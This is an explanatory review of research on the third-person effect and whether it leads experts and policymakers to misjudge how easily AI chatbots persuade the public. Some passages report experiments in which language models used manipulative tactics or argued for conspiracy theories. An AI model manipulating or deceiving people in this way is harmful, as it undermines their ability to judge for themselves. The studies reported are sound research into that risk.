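# Does the third-person effect distort expert and policymaker estimates of AI persuasion risk?

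## What the third-person effect is and when it would distort a risk estimate

The third-person effect is the tendency to believe that media messages influence other people more than oneself, and to act on that belief. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983 in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The "third persons" are everyone other than "me" and "you". Researchers have since found the belief in surveys about television violence, pornography, rap lyrics, cigarette advertising and election campaigns.

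Safety researchers, regulators, politicians and journalists worry that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could change the minds of voters, patients or investors on a large scale. People who estimate how easily this could happen usually have others in mind. If they are prone to the third-person effect, they may rate the public as easier to persuade than it is, and may also rate themselves as harder to persuade than they are.

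*The Third Person Effect* (Monck, 2007) reproduces one of Davison's own examples, which dates from 1945. Researchers had supposed that the Nazi persecution of European Jews might have made Americans view Jewish Americans more favorably. In two surveys by the Opinion Research Corporation, a polling firm, nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killings had not changed their own attitudes. In one of the surveys, the pollsters also asked about other people, and over half of the respondents expected others' attitudes to change, for better or for worse.

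The two answers are hard to reconcile, but we can't tell from them which, if either, was wrong. Respondents may have imagined a change in others that never happened. They may equally have changed themselves without noticing or wanting to admit it. Some may have made no mistake, since about a fifth of the sample did not say their own attitudes were unchanged. Davison recognized this problem and asked whether people overestimate the effect on others less than they underestimate the effect on themselves.

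### The belief and the action

Davison's hypothesis has a perceptual part, that people believe others are easier to influence than they are, and a behavioural part, that people act on this belief. He illustrated the behavioural part with a story from the Second World War. Japanese leaflets told black American soldiers at Iwo Jima that Japan had no quarrel with them and urged them to give up or desert. There was no sign that the leaflets influenced any of the soldiers, but their commanders withdrew the unit the next day, apparently because they expected the leaflets to work on the soldiers.

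Support for censorship is the behaviour that researchers have studied most. A law against manipulative chatbots, a company's safety test for persuasion or an alarmed newspaper article could each be an instance of the same thing, if its author acted on a belief about other people's weakness. (Each could also be a sensible response to a real danger.)

The evidence for the behavioural part is much weaker than for the perceptual part. In *Another Point of View* (2023), a set of essays by communication scholars on forty years of this research, Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun cite correlations of .11 to .15 between the self-other difference and behaviour. A correlation of .15 means that the difference accounts for about 2% of the variation in what people do or support. Lyons and Sun add that hardly anyone has shown the link to be causal. Mike Schmierbach, who edits the journal that published the essays,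 suggests that some people may be prone both to think themselves better than average and to want a say in what others watch and read, without either trait necessarily causing the other.

### Why others seem easier to move

Psychologists and communication researchers have offered several explanations. Three come up most often.

Self-enhancement is the wish to think well of oneself. Few people like to admit that advertising or propaganda influenced them, so they deny it. If self-enhancement explains the third-person effect, the effect should weaken or reverse when being influenced reflects well on a person. It does reverse among adolescents, who believe that cigarette advertising influences others more than themselves, but that anti-smoking advertising influences themselves more than others.

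People ascribe more influence to a message when the group it reaches is more socially distant from them or more vaguely defined. Stanford University students thought the media affected themselves least, other Stanford students somewhat more, and other Californians most.

The remaining explanation is that people have naive theories of how media work, and apply a cruder one to others than to themselves. According to *Behind the third-person effect* (2001), people judge the effect on others by something like a "magic bullet" model, in which more exposure produces more effect, but accept that the effect on themselves depends on circumstances. The paper connects this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behavior by their character and one's own by the situation.

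All three explanations suggest a wide gap between how people judge AI's influence on themselves and on others. An official estimating how far chatbots could shift "the public" is judging a large, ill-defined group and a kind of influence that few people would be proud to have felt, and the most visible fact is often the number of users. But the explanations imply different errors. Self-enhancement mainly lowers people's ratings of the influence on themselves, while the magic-bullet theory raises their ratings of the influence on others, which are the ratings that go into a risk estimate.

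### The self-other gap and its three readings

A little notation helps here. Let O′ be the influence on others that a person perceives, and S′ the influence on himself or herself that the same person perceives. The self-other gap is

G = O′ − S′

Most researchers in the field compute exactly this subtraction from two answers on a questionnaire. Now write O and S, without the marks, for the true effects on others and on the rater. Adding and subtracting them gives

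G = (O − S) + (O′ − O) − (S′ − S)

The gap G is therefore the real difference in susceptibility between others and oneself, plus the error about others, minus the error about oneself. A positive G can come from overestimating others' susceptibility, underestimating one's own, correctly believing that one is harder to persuade, or any mixture of these.

Suppose a regulator expects a conversation with a chatbot to move the average citizen by 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and herself by 2, a gap of 6 points. The table compares her two estimates with four possibilities for the true effects.

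| True effect on others (O) | True effect on her (S) | Error about others (O′ − O) | Error about herself (S′ − S) | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +6 | 0 | She overrates others |
| 5 | 5 | +3 | −3 | She overrates others and underrates herself |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | −6 | She underrates herself |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None: she is harder to move |

Her answers, and therefore her gap, are the same in every row, but her estimate of the danger to the public depends only on O′. If the true effects are 2 and 2, she has overstated the public's susceptibility fourfold. If they are 8 and 8, her estimate for the public is correct, but she wrongly thinks that she would notice and resist what others would not. That mistake is also a risk, since she may be reading chatbot summaries while she drafts the rules, but making the rules for the public tougher or looser would not correct it.

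The absence of a gap doesn't prove much either. A colleague who expects everyone, himself included, to move by 8 points when the true figure is 2 has no gap, but he still overestimates the effect on the public by 6 points.

For a representative sample of the general public, arithmetic removes one of the readings. Everybody is an "other" to everybody else, so across a whole population the average of O equals the average of S and the real differences cancel. An average gap in such a sample must then be error of some kind, provided that people mean the same thing by a given rating in both answers. The subtraction still cannot divide the error between others and self. In the surveys of two midwestern American cities behind *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects*, almost 90% of respondents judged that the media influenced them less than others.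 They cannot all have been below the median. (They could just about have been below the mean, if a small minority were extremely easy to move.)

Experts are not a representative sample. They have often met the arguments before and may hold firmer views, so for them O − S may well be positive. *Not All Perceptual Gaps Were Created Equal* (2018) argues on similar grounds that researchers should not count a gap as a bias if it rests on reasonably accurate information about oneself and others. Some evidence supports this even among ordinary citizens. *Why we should rethink the third-person effect* (Lyons, 2022) found that 62–68% of the Americans who thought themselves less susceptible than others to false news were in fact less susceptible than average.

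### When the third-person effect would distort an expert's estimate

For the third-person effect to distort expert estimates of AI persuasion, three things must hold.

1. Experts show a self-other gap: they rate AI's influence on the public above its influence on themselves.
2. Experts overrate the public: their predictions exceed the effects that researchers have measured.
3. The gap, or the habit of mind behind it, helps to cause the overrating.

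Surveys can show whether experts think other people are more easily persuaded than they are, but this gap would not distort a risk estimate if their predictions about the public were accurate. Experts might also overestimate the public's susceptibility for reasons unrelated to how they see themselves. They may have treated a laboratory result as a forecast, believed a vendor's exaggerated claim, or deliberately set the estimate high to err on the side of caution. The remedy depends on the cause. Reminding experts that they are susceptible too would do little to help someone who has misread an experiment.

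Causation is the hardest of the three to establish. Altay and Acerbi (2023) found that the belief that others are more vulnerable was the strongest predictor of how dangerous people in Britain and the United States thought misinformation was, but they surveyed the public and measured only perceptions. Even a survey of experts that measured real error would have a statistical problem, because the rating O′ appears in both the gap, O′ − S′, and the overestimate, O′ − O. A higher rating for others widens the gap and increases the error, so the two would correlate even if the experts answered at random. Schmierbach raises a related concern in *Another Point of View* that where a gap predicts support for restrictions, the rating of others may explain all of the relationship and the self-rating none of it.

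An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could have a group of experts talk to a persuasive chatbot, show a random half of them how far their own answers had moved, and then ask all of them to predict the effect on the public. If the experts who saw their own results predicted a smaller effect than the others did, that would suggest their self-image had influenced their predictions. It would not suggest this if both groups made the same predictions and the experts who saw their results only raised their estimate of their own susceptibility.

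### How researchers measure persuasion

To show that someone has overestimated an effect, we need a measured effect to compare with their prediction. Most experiments on AI persuasion ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement on a scale. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), for example, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 ("strongly disagree") through 50 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). A "point" is one step on such a scale.

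Researchers then randomly assign some participants to receive the message and others to a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the message. The persuasion effect is the message group's average score minus the control group's. If the message group ends at 57 and the control group at 50, the effect is 7 points. Without a control group, researchers might credit the message with a shift that would have happened anyway, perhaps because people answer differently when asked a question a second time.

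A chatbot's measured effect depends on what the control group does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, control participants turned over information cards that already favoured one side. The study therefore measures what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, which may be less than it would add if participants had read nothing.

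An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a tenth of the participants moved from one end of the scale to the other, so it does not show that one person in ten changed sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likens a 10-point move to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. For an outcome with only two values, such as signing a petition or not, researchers subtract the share who sign in the control group from the share who sign after talking to the AI, and report the difference in percentage points. If 30% sign after talking to the AI and 20% sign in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points, which does mean that one person in ten acted differently.

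Many papers also state their results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. The same result can look very different in different units. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a language model argued for a conspiracy theory, and belief in it rose by 13.6 points from an average of about 55. That is a rise of 25%, and also of 1.19 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions of psychology. An effect of 1.19 implies a standard deviation of only about 11 points. The starting answers lay close together because the researchers had asked for theories that participants were unsure about. In a sample whose answers covered the whole scale, with a standard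 deviation of 30, the same 13.6 points would be 0.45 standard deviations.

(The experiment also had no untreated control group. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier studies of the same design had found almost no change among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Their figure is a change from before to after, and a reader has to take that earlier finding on trust.)

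### Persuasion, manipulation and false belief

Experiments differ in their units and in what they count as success. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" broadly, for any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist. The term covers both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide. They treat deception, which plants false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Simon instead reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something different.

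In practice, honest persuasion and manipulation can be hard to separate. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client about his body. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation, but they call their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it records whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour and cannot separate the effects of honest arguments from those of manipulative ones. They also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

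Belief in a false claim differs from an opinion about policy because it is a judgement of fact. Costello and colleagues measured whether participants came to think that a conspiracy theory was true. Whether a belief is true does not show whether the person was manipulated, since an honest argument can be mistaken and manipulation can lead to a true belief. Action is a separate outcome. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports effects of more than 10 percentage points on signing a real petition, and no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlate with its effects on behaviour.

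People often cite a study of one of these outcomes as evidence about another, which can make an expert seem wrong when the study did not test the expert's claim. For example, a politician might warn that AI will manipulate voters, and a critic might reply with an experiment in which a chatbot offered facts about a tax proposal and moved opinion by a few points. The difference between the warning and the result does not measure how far the politician overestimates the public's susceptibility, because the experiment tested the effect of facts on policy opinions rather than the manipulation of voters. The same mistake can make a forecaster seem right, when people treat a large shift in opinion on an obscure policy question as proof of a prediction about votes.

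## Surveys of how people rate AI's influence on themselves and on others

The self-other gap is one of the most dependable findings in communication research. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and experiments with members of the public and students. These studies show how wide the gap usually is and which messages widen it. A smaller, newer group of studies covers content made with AI.

### How large the gap is

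Meta-analyses combine the results of many of these studies into one estimate. The first, from 2000, covered 121 comparisons in 32 published and unpublished studies and put the overall gap at r = .50, which is large by psychology's usual conventions. Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, gathered 372 comparisons from 106 studies. They found that the gap hardly depended on how researchers ran their studies, but did depend on whether being influenced by the message would be a good thing, and on whether the "others" seemed vulnerable, similar to the respondent, or likely to be in the audience.

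The 2000 meta-analysis found a larger gap among college students than among other people, and in convenience samples than in random ones. Students may show a larger gap because they think they are smarter than other people. If so, AI experts could show a large gap too, since they have more reason than most students to think they know better. The result may instead reflect researchers' reliance on student samples, in which case the pooled figure overstates the gap among the general public.

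### Desirable and undesirable influence

The reversal among adolescents for anti-smoking advertising suggests that the gap depends on how desirable the influence is. The desirability of the message made no significant difference in the 2000 meta-analysis, but Sun and colleagues, who had three times as many comparisons, found that it mattered a great deal.

*The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes the same data but includes only the studies of advertising. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations. A positive number means that people thought others were more influenced than themselves.

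| Influence of the message | All media (Sun and colleagues) | Advertising only (Moser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Ambiguous | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Desirable | −0.17 | −0.47 |

The −0.17 is not reliably different from zero, so Sun and colleagues could not say that the gap reverses. Moser and colleagues think the mixture of messages hid the reversal. A person might agree with a rap song against violence but dislike rap, and so report little influence. Advertisements are mainly meant to persuade, which makes a question about their influence clearer. But someone who never drinks still has no good answer when a researcher asks how much an advertisement against drink-driving would influence him.

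The −0.47 comes from only seven comparisons. In a larger set of 33, all on public service announcements, the reversal was much smaller, at −0.16. Moser and colleagues also left out studies they judged unsuitable, and the original analysis of the announcements had found only −0.09. I trust the direction of the reversal more than its size. The gap for undesirable messages is far more reliable, since it barely changed between the two analyses.

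This matters for surveys about AI because the same chatbot can have a desirable or an undesirable influence. Researchers should expect a wide gap if they ask how much AI "manipulates" people, but a narrow or reversed gap if they ask how much it helps people give up a false belief, even if the chatbot is equally persuasive in both cases. Nearly all the surveys described below asked about deepfakes or misinformation, where the influence is undesirable.

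A wider gap does not always mean a higher estimate of the influence on others, either. In *Another Point of View*, the communication scholar Patrick Meirick recalls his own study of political advertisements. Participants thought that their own side's advertisement influenced the public more than the opposing candidate's did, but the gap was narrower for their own side's advertisement because they also admitted that it influenced them more.

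### What predicts fear of misinformation

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, came closest to addressing whether the gap raises estimates of danger. They ran two surveys in the United Kingdom in early 2022, with 300 people in each, and repeated them in the United States with 302 and 299 people. They preregistered the surveys, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were not representative of either country. At least half of the participants in the first survey had a bachelor's degree.

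In the first survey, participants rated how big a problem made-up news is in their country, whether false or misleading news is a problem for democracy, and how serious a threat "fake news" is to society. Altay and Acerbi averaged these into a measure of perceived danger and tested five possible predictors of it:

- **Negative attitudes to new technologies.** Participants rated three statements, one of them about the fear that someone is using technology to watch and listen to them.
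- **Belief in simple solutions.** One of the four statements was "Most societal problems have a clear cause and a clear solution".
- **Belief in a dangerous world.** One of the three statements was "Any day now, chaos and anarchy could erupt around us".
- **Difficulty of spotting misinformation.** Participants rated whether they themselves, their friends and family, and people in general can identify false or misleading news. Low agreement counted as high difficulty.
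- **The self-other gap.** Altay and Acerbi took the same three answers and subtracted the average for the two groups of others from the participant's rating of himself or herself.

On the scale from 1 to 7, British participants rated their own ability 5.14, that of friends and family 4.18 and that of people in general 3.47. American participants gave almost the same ratings of 5.13, 4.17 and 3.27. Across the surveys, 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they themselves were, and 18% thought the opposite.

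The next table shows how each predictor related to perceived danger, where r is the predictor's simple correlation with perceived danger and b is its regression coefficient with the other four predictors held constant.

| Predictor | UK r | UK b | US r | US b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to new technologies | .16 | .08 | .01 | .01 |
| Simple solutions | .13 | .05 | .14 | .08 |
| Dangerous world | .17 | .02 | .10 | .05 |
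| Difficulty of spotting misinformation | .14 | .03 | .14 | .07 |
| Self-other gap | .28 | .10 | .30 | .07 |

The gap had the highest correlation with perceived danger in both countries, and it was the only predictor whose coefficient was statistically significant in both. In the American regression, though, belief in simple solutions had a slightly larger coefficient. Together, the five predictors accounted for only about 10% of the variation in perceived danger.

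Altay and Acerbi then tested each rating behind the gap separately. Low confidence in people in general correlated with perceived danger at .26 in the UK and .30 in the US, almost as strongly as the whole gap did in the UK and just as strongly in the US. High confidence in oneself correlated more weakly, at .14 and .16, and the rating of friends and family had no significant relationship with perceived danger. So the people who worried most about misinformation were mainly those who thought people in general could not recognize it, and how they rated themselves added little.

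### Why the correlation does not show that the danger is overrated

People who believe the public is bad at spotting misinformation can reasonably consider misinformation more dangerous, and they could be right about both. The correlation between these beliefs is what we'd expect of people who are thinking consistently.

A correlation also doesn't measure the general level of the ratings. Altay and Acerbi would have obtained the same correlations whether every participant had rated the danger one point too low or one point too high.

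The direction of causation is also unclear, despite the "because" in the title. People who have read many alarming articles about fake news may conclude that others are gullible. The questions were also about the ability to recognize false news, not susceptibility to persuasion, and a person can recognize propaganda and still become a little more hostile to its target.

Altay and Acerbi, citing Lyons, accept that the gap need not be a bias. They still suspect that their participants were too pessimistic about other people, but they base this on other research. In that research, people recognized false news as false more readily than they recognized true news as true, and they mostly avoided unreliable sources.

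Altay and Acerbi's second survey examined whether people who see misinformation as more dangerous are more willing to spread alarm about it. Participants saw four alarmist headlines about misinformation, laid out as Facebook posts, and rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to like and to share them. A one-point higher rating of the danger was associated with a rise in willingness to share of 0.49 in the UK and 0.59 in the US, and a rise in willingness to like of 0.41 and 0.51. If people behave as they say they would, the most worried help to spread alarm, and journalists or politicians who judge public concern from social media would overestimate it. But few people who say they would share a headline actually do, and Altay and Acerbi did not measure the self-other gap in this survey.

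### Deepfakes and AI-written misinformation

Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *Support for deepfake regulation*, surveyed 1,361 people in German- and French-speaking Switzerland in September 2023. On average, respondents rated the influence of deepfakes at 3.53 on their own opinions and 4.70 on those of the Swiss population, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations.

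Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, found in all three of his studies in the United States and Singapore that participants thought deepfakes influenced others more than themselves. They also thought they were better than others at telling deepfakes from real footage. Both beliefs were stronger among people with high cognitive ability, but the size of a person's gap in perceived influence did not predict their score on a detection test.

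*Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (Chen and Chiu, 2026), a study from Taiwan, reports something similar for people who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI. Chen and Chiu showed 497 people a false health message in the style of LINE, a messaging app that nearly everyone in Taiwan uses. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages, and Chen and Chiu adapted the others from circulating rumors. Participants then rated the message's influence on themselves and on the general public.

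The gap was wider among people with higher AI literacy (β = .22), more confidence in their ability to verify health information (.24) and a stronger disposition to think critically (.18). β is the difference in the gap, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the trait. The gap was narrower among people who said judging the message took more mental effort (−.30), and this was the strongest relationship. Chen and Chiu suggest that people who find the task hard realize that everyone is vulnerable.

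The correlation between AI literacy and the self-other gap may reflect little more than confidence. Participants rated their own AI literacy, including their skill at spotting AI's errors. A confident person will rate his literacy high and the message's influence on him low, whatever he actually knows. I therefore don't think the study supports the conclusion that knowing about AI makes people feel superior, or that AI experts must have the widest gap.

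In their second experiment, which had a similar result, Chen and Chiu randomly assigned 378 people to one of three short lessons or to a control group that read about travel. The gap fell by 0.38 points after a lesson on how AI works and why it makes things up, by 0.45 after training in fact-checking, and by 0.52 after a lesson on recognizing emotional manipulation. All three reductions were significant compared with the control group. People taught about AI thus ended up with a narrower gap, although people who called themselves AI-literate had a wider one. But the lessons lasted only fifteen or twenty minutes, so they may not show how a career in machine learning affects the gap, and both samples were convenience samples.

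In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that respondents recognized that it easily influences them too. Those who perceived more influence, on themselves or on others, were more inclined to take corrective action but no more inclined to favor restrictions. Participants in *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study in three countries, also acknowledged that AI-generated content could fool them, but they still saw others as more vulnerable. The size of this gap doesn't show how much danger people perceive. Someone who rates the influence on themselves at 5 and on others at 6 has the same gap as someone who answers 1 and 2, but considers the danger much greater.

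### Whether AI content widens the gap

These studies give no sign that the gap between perceived influence on others and on oneself is larger for deepfakes than for other undesirable messages. The Swiss gap for deepfakes is 0.77, slightly below the averages of 0.86 for undesirable messages of all kinds and 0.83 for undesirable advertisements. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in country, decade and wording.

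The wording of a question alone can affect the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others more than its subject does. Altay and Acerbi asked about misinformation in general, with no mention of AI. Their figures convert to a gap between oneself and people in general of about 1.4 standard deviations of the ratings in the UK and 1.5 in the US. The same calculation for the Swiss survey gives 0.74, about half as much. The difference is probably in part because Altay and Acerbi asked about ability, which most people like to claim, rather than influence.

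A fair test would compare the gaps for the same kind of message with and without AI's involvement, as Chen and Chiu's first experiment did. They report a wider gap for messages about public health than about preventive care, but they describe no difference between messages written by GPT-4 and by people. Participants could hardly tell the two apart, so the experiment tested the effect of AI authorship more than people's ideas about AI.

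All of these studies concern content that people read or watch. None asked participants how much a conversation with a chatbot had changed their own mind or would change other people's, though many AI safety researchers worry about this kind of persuasion. The gap between the two ratings might be wider for conversations, because they seem more manipulative than posts. Or it might be narrower, if people see the chatbot as a helpful adviser and don't mind having listened to it.

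### What the two ratings leave out

The usual survey questions don't separate susceptibility from exposure. A person who never sees deepfakes can truthfully say that deepfakes have little influence on her opinions, and she may think that others see far more of them. Sun and colleagues found that the gap between people's ratings of influence on themselves and on others depends on whether the others are a likely audience for the content, so respondents seem to take exposure into account. Part of the gap may therefore reflect beliefs about who sees the content rather than who is easier to persuade.

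The two questions also differ in whether they concern one person or a whole population. Suppose a Swiss respondent believes that deepfakes strongly influence one person in ten and have no effect on the rest. She might rate their influence on herself as nil and their influence on "the population" as considerable, because one in ten is a lot of people. Both ratings are correct if she is one of the people deepfakes don't influence.

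Most scales give participants no way to report that a message backfired. Meirick let participants say that an advertisement had moved them away from its sponsor, and on average they reported that the opposing candidate's advertisement had made them feel less favorable towards that candidate. On an ordinary scale from "no influence" to "strong influence", some of them would presumably have chosen "no influence".

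Above all, the ratings have no unit that anyone could check. The Swiss average of 4.70 does not correspond to any number of points on an attitude scale or any share of votes. A respondent who expects deepfakes to shift opinion by 2 points out of 100 and one who expects 20 might both choose 5. If the true shift were 2 points, the second would be overestimating it tenfold despite giving the same rating as the first.

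## Studies that check perceived influence against actual influence

To find out whether people overestimate a message's influence on others or underestimate its influence on themselves, researchers have to measure its actual influence as well as its perceived influence. Few studies do both, and the earliest disagreed. In 1991, Gunther showed participants a negative newspaper article about an American police chief and compared their opinion of him with a control group's. Participants' estimates of the article's influence on themselves were closer to its measured effect than their estimates of its influence on others. A 1988 study of defamatory news had found the opposite.

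Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, explain why these results are hard to interpret. Gunther's participants rated the police chief from −9 to +9, then rated the article's influence on a separate 19-point scale with "no change" in the middle. An answer of +2 on the second scale did not necessarily mean a shift of two points on the first, so a mismatch between perceived and actual influence might show only that people use the two scales differently.

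### Asking the same questions four times

Douglas and Sutton solved this problem by measuring perceived and actual change on the same scale. In their first study, psychology students in New Zealand rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7. A week later they read an argument against gun control and rated the statements four more times, for their own and their classmates' opinions, both now and before reading. Subtracting the "before" ratings from the "now" ratings gives the change each student perceived in themselves and in their classmates.

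The students were also one another's classmates. Their average actual change is therefore the right answer to both questions, about themselves and about others.

The next two studies replaced the one-week wait with a randomly assigned control group that read nothing. *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* (Douglas and Sutton, 2008) did the same, using claims that Princess Diana's death was no accident. The table gives the average changes on the 7-point scale.

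| Text | Participants | Actual change | Perceived change in self | Perceived change in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 65 students | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| In favor of fossil fuels | 87 students | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Against fossil fuels | 92 friends and relatives of students | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Diana conspiracy theories | 96 students | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

In all four studies, participants significantly underestimated how much the text had changed their own opinion. Their estimates for other people never differed significantly from the actual change.

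In the Diana study, participants estimated that others had changed by 0.71 and that they themselves had changed by 0.15, a gap of 0.56. They underestimated the change in themselves by 0.78 and the change in others by 0.22, so none of the gap came from overestimating the change in others. Such overestimation contributed visibly only in the study of the text against fossil fuels, where it accounted for 0.13 of a gap of 0.35, and even that could be due to chance.

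### Why people missed the change in themselves

Participants seem to have misremembered their earlier views. In the Diana study, the control group's average agreement with the conspiracy theories was 1.75. People who had read the claims averaged 2.68, but recalled their earlier agreement as 2.53. They had become more inclined to believe the theories but thought they had changed little. Douglas and Sutton compare this to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one had expected it.

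Faulty memory would produce a self-other gap even in people with no wish to look good. The text against fossil fuels offers a partial test, since most people would be happy to admit that an environmental argument had persuaded them. Participants admitted to more change than those in the other studies did, but still less than had occurred. The test is weak because many already agreed with the text and had little room to move up the scale.

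The students judged well how much their classmates' opinions changed, but misjudged what those opinions were. In the gun control study, they rated their classmates as more pro-gun than themselves, at 3.66 against 2.94 on average, a gap that cannot exist across a whole class. An official who made the same mistake would be too pessimistic about what the public believes but right about how much a message would change those beliefs.

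### How good the estimates for others were

The studies were small, so a difference could be large without being statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics suggests that the gun control study and the study of the text against fossil fuels are each compatible with participants overestimating the change in others by about 60%, which is enough to matter in a risk estimate.

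All four texts also persuaded readers, moving them by between half a point and one point. Estimates of the effect on others varied little, from 0.33 to 0.71. Perhaps the participants judged each text well, or perhaps people asked about others "before" and "now" tend to give answers about half a point apart whatever they have read. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test whether participants notice when a text persuades nobody. Without that test, the studies cannot show that people would recognize a weak message, which the American commanders at Iwo Jima apparently failed to do.

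The "others" whom participants judged in these studies were also classmates, or in one case friends and relatives of students at the same university. People usually think a message has more influence on groups more distant from themselves. In the gun control study, the students did not rate the text's influence on the general public significantly higher than its influence on their classmates. But they rated both on a scale from "not at all" to "very much", and the study did not measure the text's actual influence on the public.

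If the ordinary question about "influence" measures the same thing as the before-and-after ratings, people with a wide gap on one should have a wide gap on the other. The two gaps correlated at .40 in the study of the text in favor of fossil fuels, but at about zero in the other two studies from 2004. Douglas and Sutton attribute one of the near-zero correlations to wording and the other to a vaguely defined group of "others". Most surveys of the third-person effect ask only the ordinary question, so the accuracy of the before-and-after estimates may not carry over to them.

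### Election polls

The clearest contrary result comes from *Perceived Versus Actual Polling Effects* (2018), in which 308 people rated political candidates before and after seeing an opinion poll result, and estimated how much the poll had changed their own and others' ratings. Like Douglas and Sutton's participants, they underestimated the change in themselves, but they also overestimated the change in others.

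A poll can move people towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. In *Another Point of View*, Meirick notes that people who had moved in either direction thought others had moved further in that same direction, so some of them must have been wrong. Meirick attributes this to false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people react as we do.

If false consensus is the cause, people overestimate the effect on others partly because they project their own reaction onto everyone, including those who reacted the opposite way. The overestimate might be smaller for a chatbot that argues for one side, because most of the people it moves will move in the same direction. Sorting people by the direction they moved makes them look more mistaken about themselves than they are, because ratings fluctuate by chance from day to day and the sorting counts some of that fluctuation as persuasion.

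In *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?*, Heo, Moon and colleagues (2025) ran two surveys with a total of 1,001 respondents, each questioned twice. People underestimated a poll's effect on themselves when it weakened their initial opinion, but not when it strengthened that opinion. Poor memory alone would make people miss both kinds of change, so the wish to appear consistent or independent probably plays a part too. This suggests that experts with firm views are most likely to miss changes that lead them away from their own position.

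### Tests with true and false headlines

Other researchers have tested whether people can tell true news from false. Their samples are far larger, but they measure something less closely related to persuasion.

*Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021) used two nationally representative surveys from around the 2018 American midterm elections. Respondents rated the accuracy of twelve headlines formatted as Facebook posts, eight from mainstream outlets and four false. Each person's score was their average rating of the mainstream headlines minus their average rating of the false ones, and the researchers ranked everyone by score on a scale from 1 to 100. Respondents also rated their own ability to recognize made-up news relative to other Americans.

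Three in four respondents ranked themselves higher than their score warranted (overplacement), and the average respondent did so by 22 percentiles. People in the lowest-scoring quarter put themselves at around the 63rd percentile, and those in the highest-scoring quarter at the 74th. The correlation between perceived and actual ability was only .08 in one survey and .10 in the other.

The low scorers' extreme overconfidence is partly a statistical artifact. If everyone gave themselves the same rank regardless of ability, the lowest scorers would still be the most overconfident. The test also had only twelve headlines, so some people scored in the bottom quarter through bad luck. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how much of the pattern comes from such artifacts and how much from poor performers being unable to see their own mistakes. Neither artifact explains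 why about 90% of respondents considered themselves above average.

In three national surveys with 10,004 respondents, Lyons (2022) found that 62–68% of people who thought themselves less susceptible than others really were less susceptible than average. The other 32–38% were not. This finding is compatible with the earlier result, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two use different standards. A woman at the 60th percentile who puts herself at the 80th is right that she is better than average, but she still overestimates her rank by 20 percentile points.

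Lyons's figure of 62–68% also does not show that most people judge their own susceptibility well. If people knew nothing about their susceptibility, about half of those who claimed to be less susceptible than the median would be right by luck. That share would be higher if "average" refers to the mean and a few very gullible people raise it.

Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, dispute that people lack insight into how well they tell true news from false. They think this insight can't be measured well by one or two questions at the end of a survey that ask people to compare themselves with all Americans. They had 500 people judge 70 true and 70 false headlines and say after each one how confident they were.

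From these answers, Dobbs and colleagues calculated d′, which measures how well a person separates true headlines from false ones, and meta-d′, which measures, in the same units, how well the person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their mistakes. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ equals 1 when a person's confidence fully reflects what they know. All the demographic groups showed good insight by this measure. Republicans were less accurate than Democrats, but on a politically balanced set of headlines their confidence tracked their accuracy slightly better. When people believed a false headline, they tended to know that they might be wrong.

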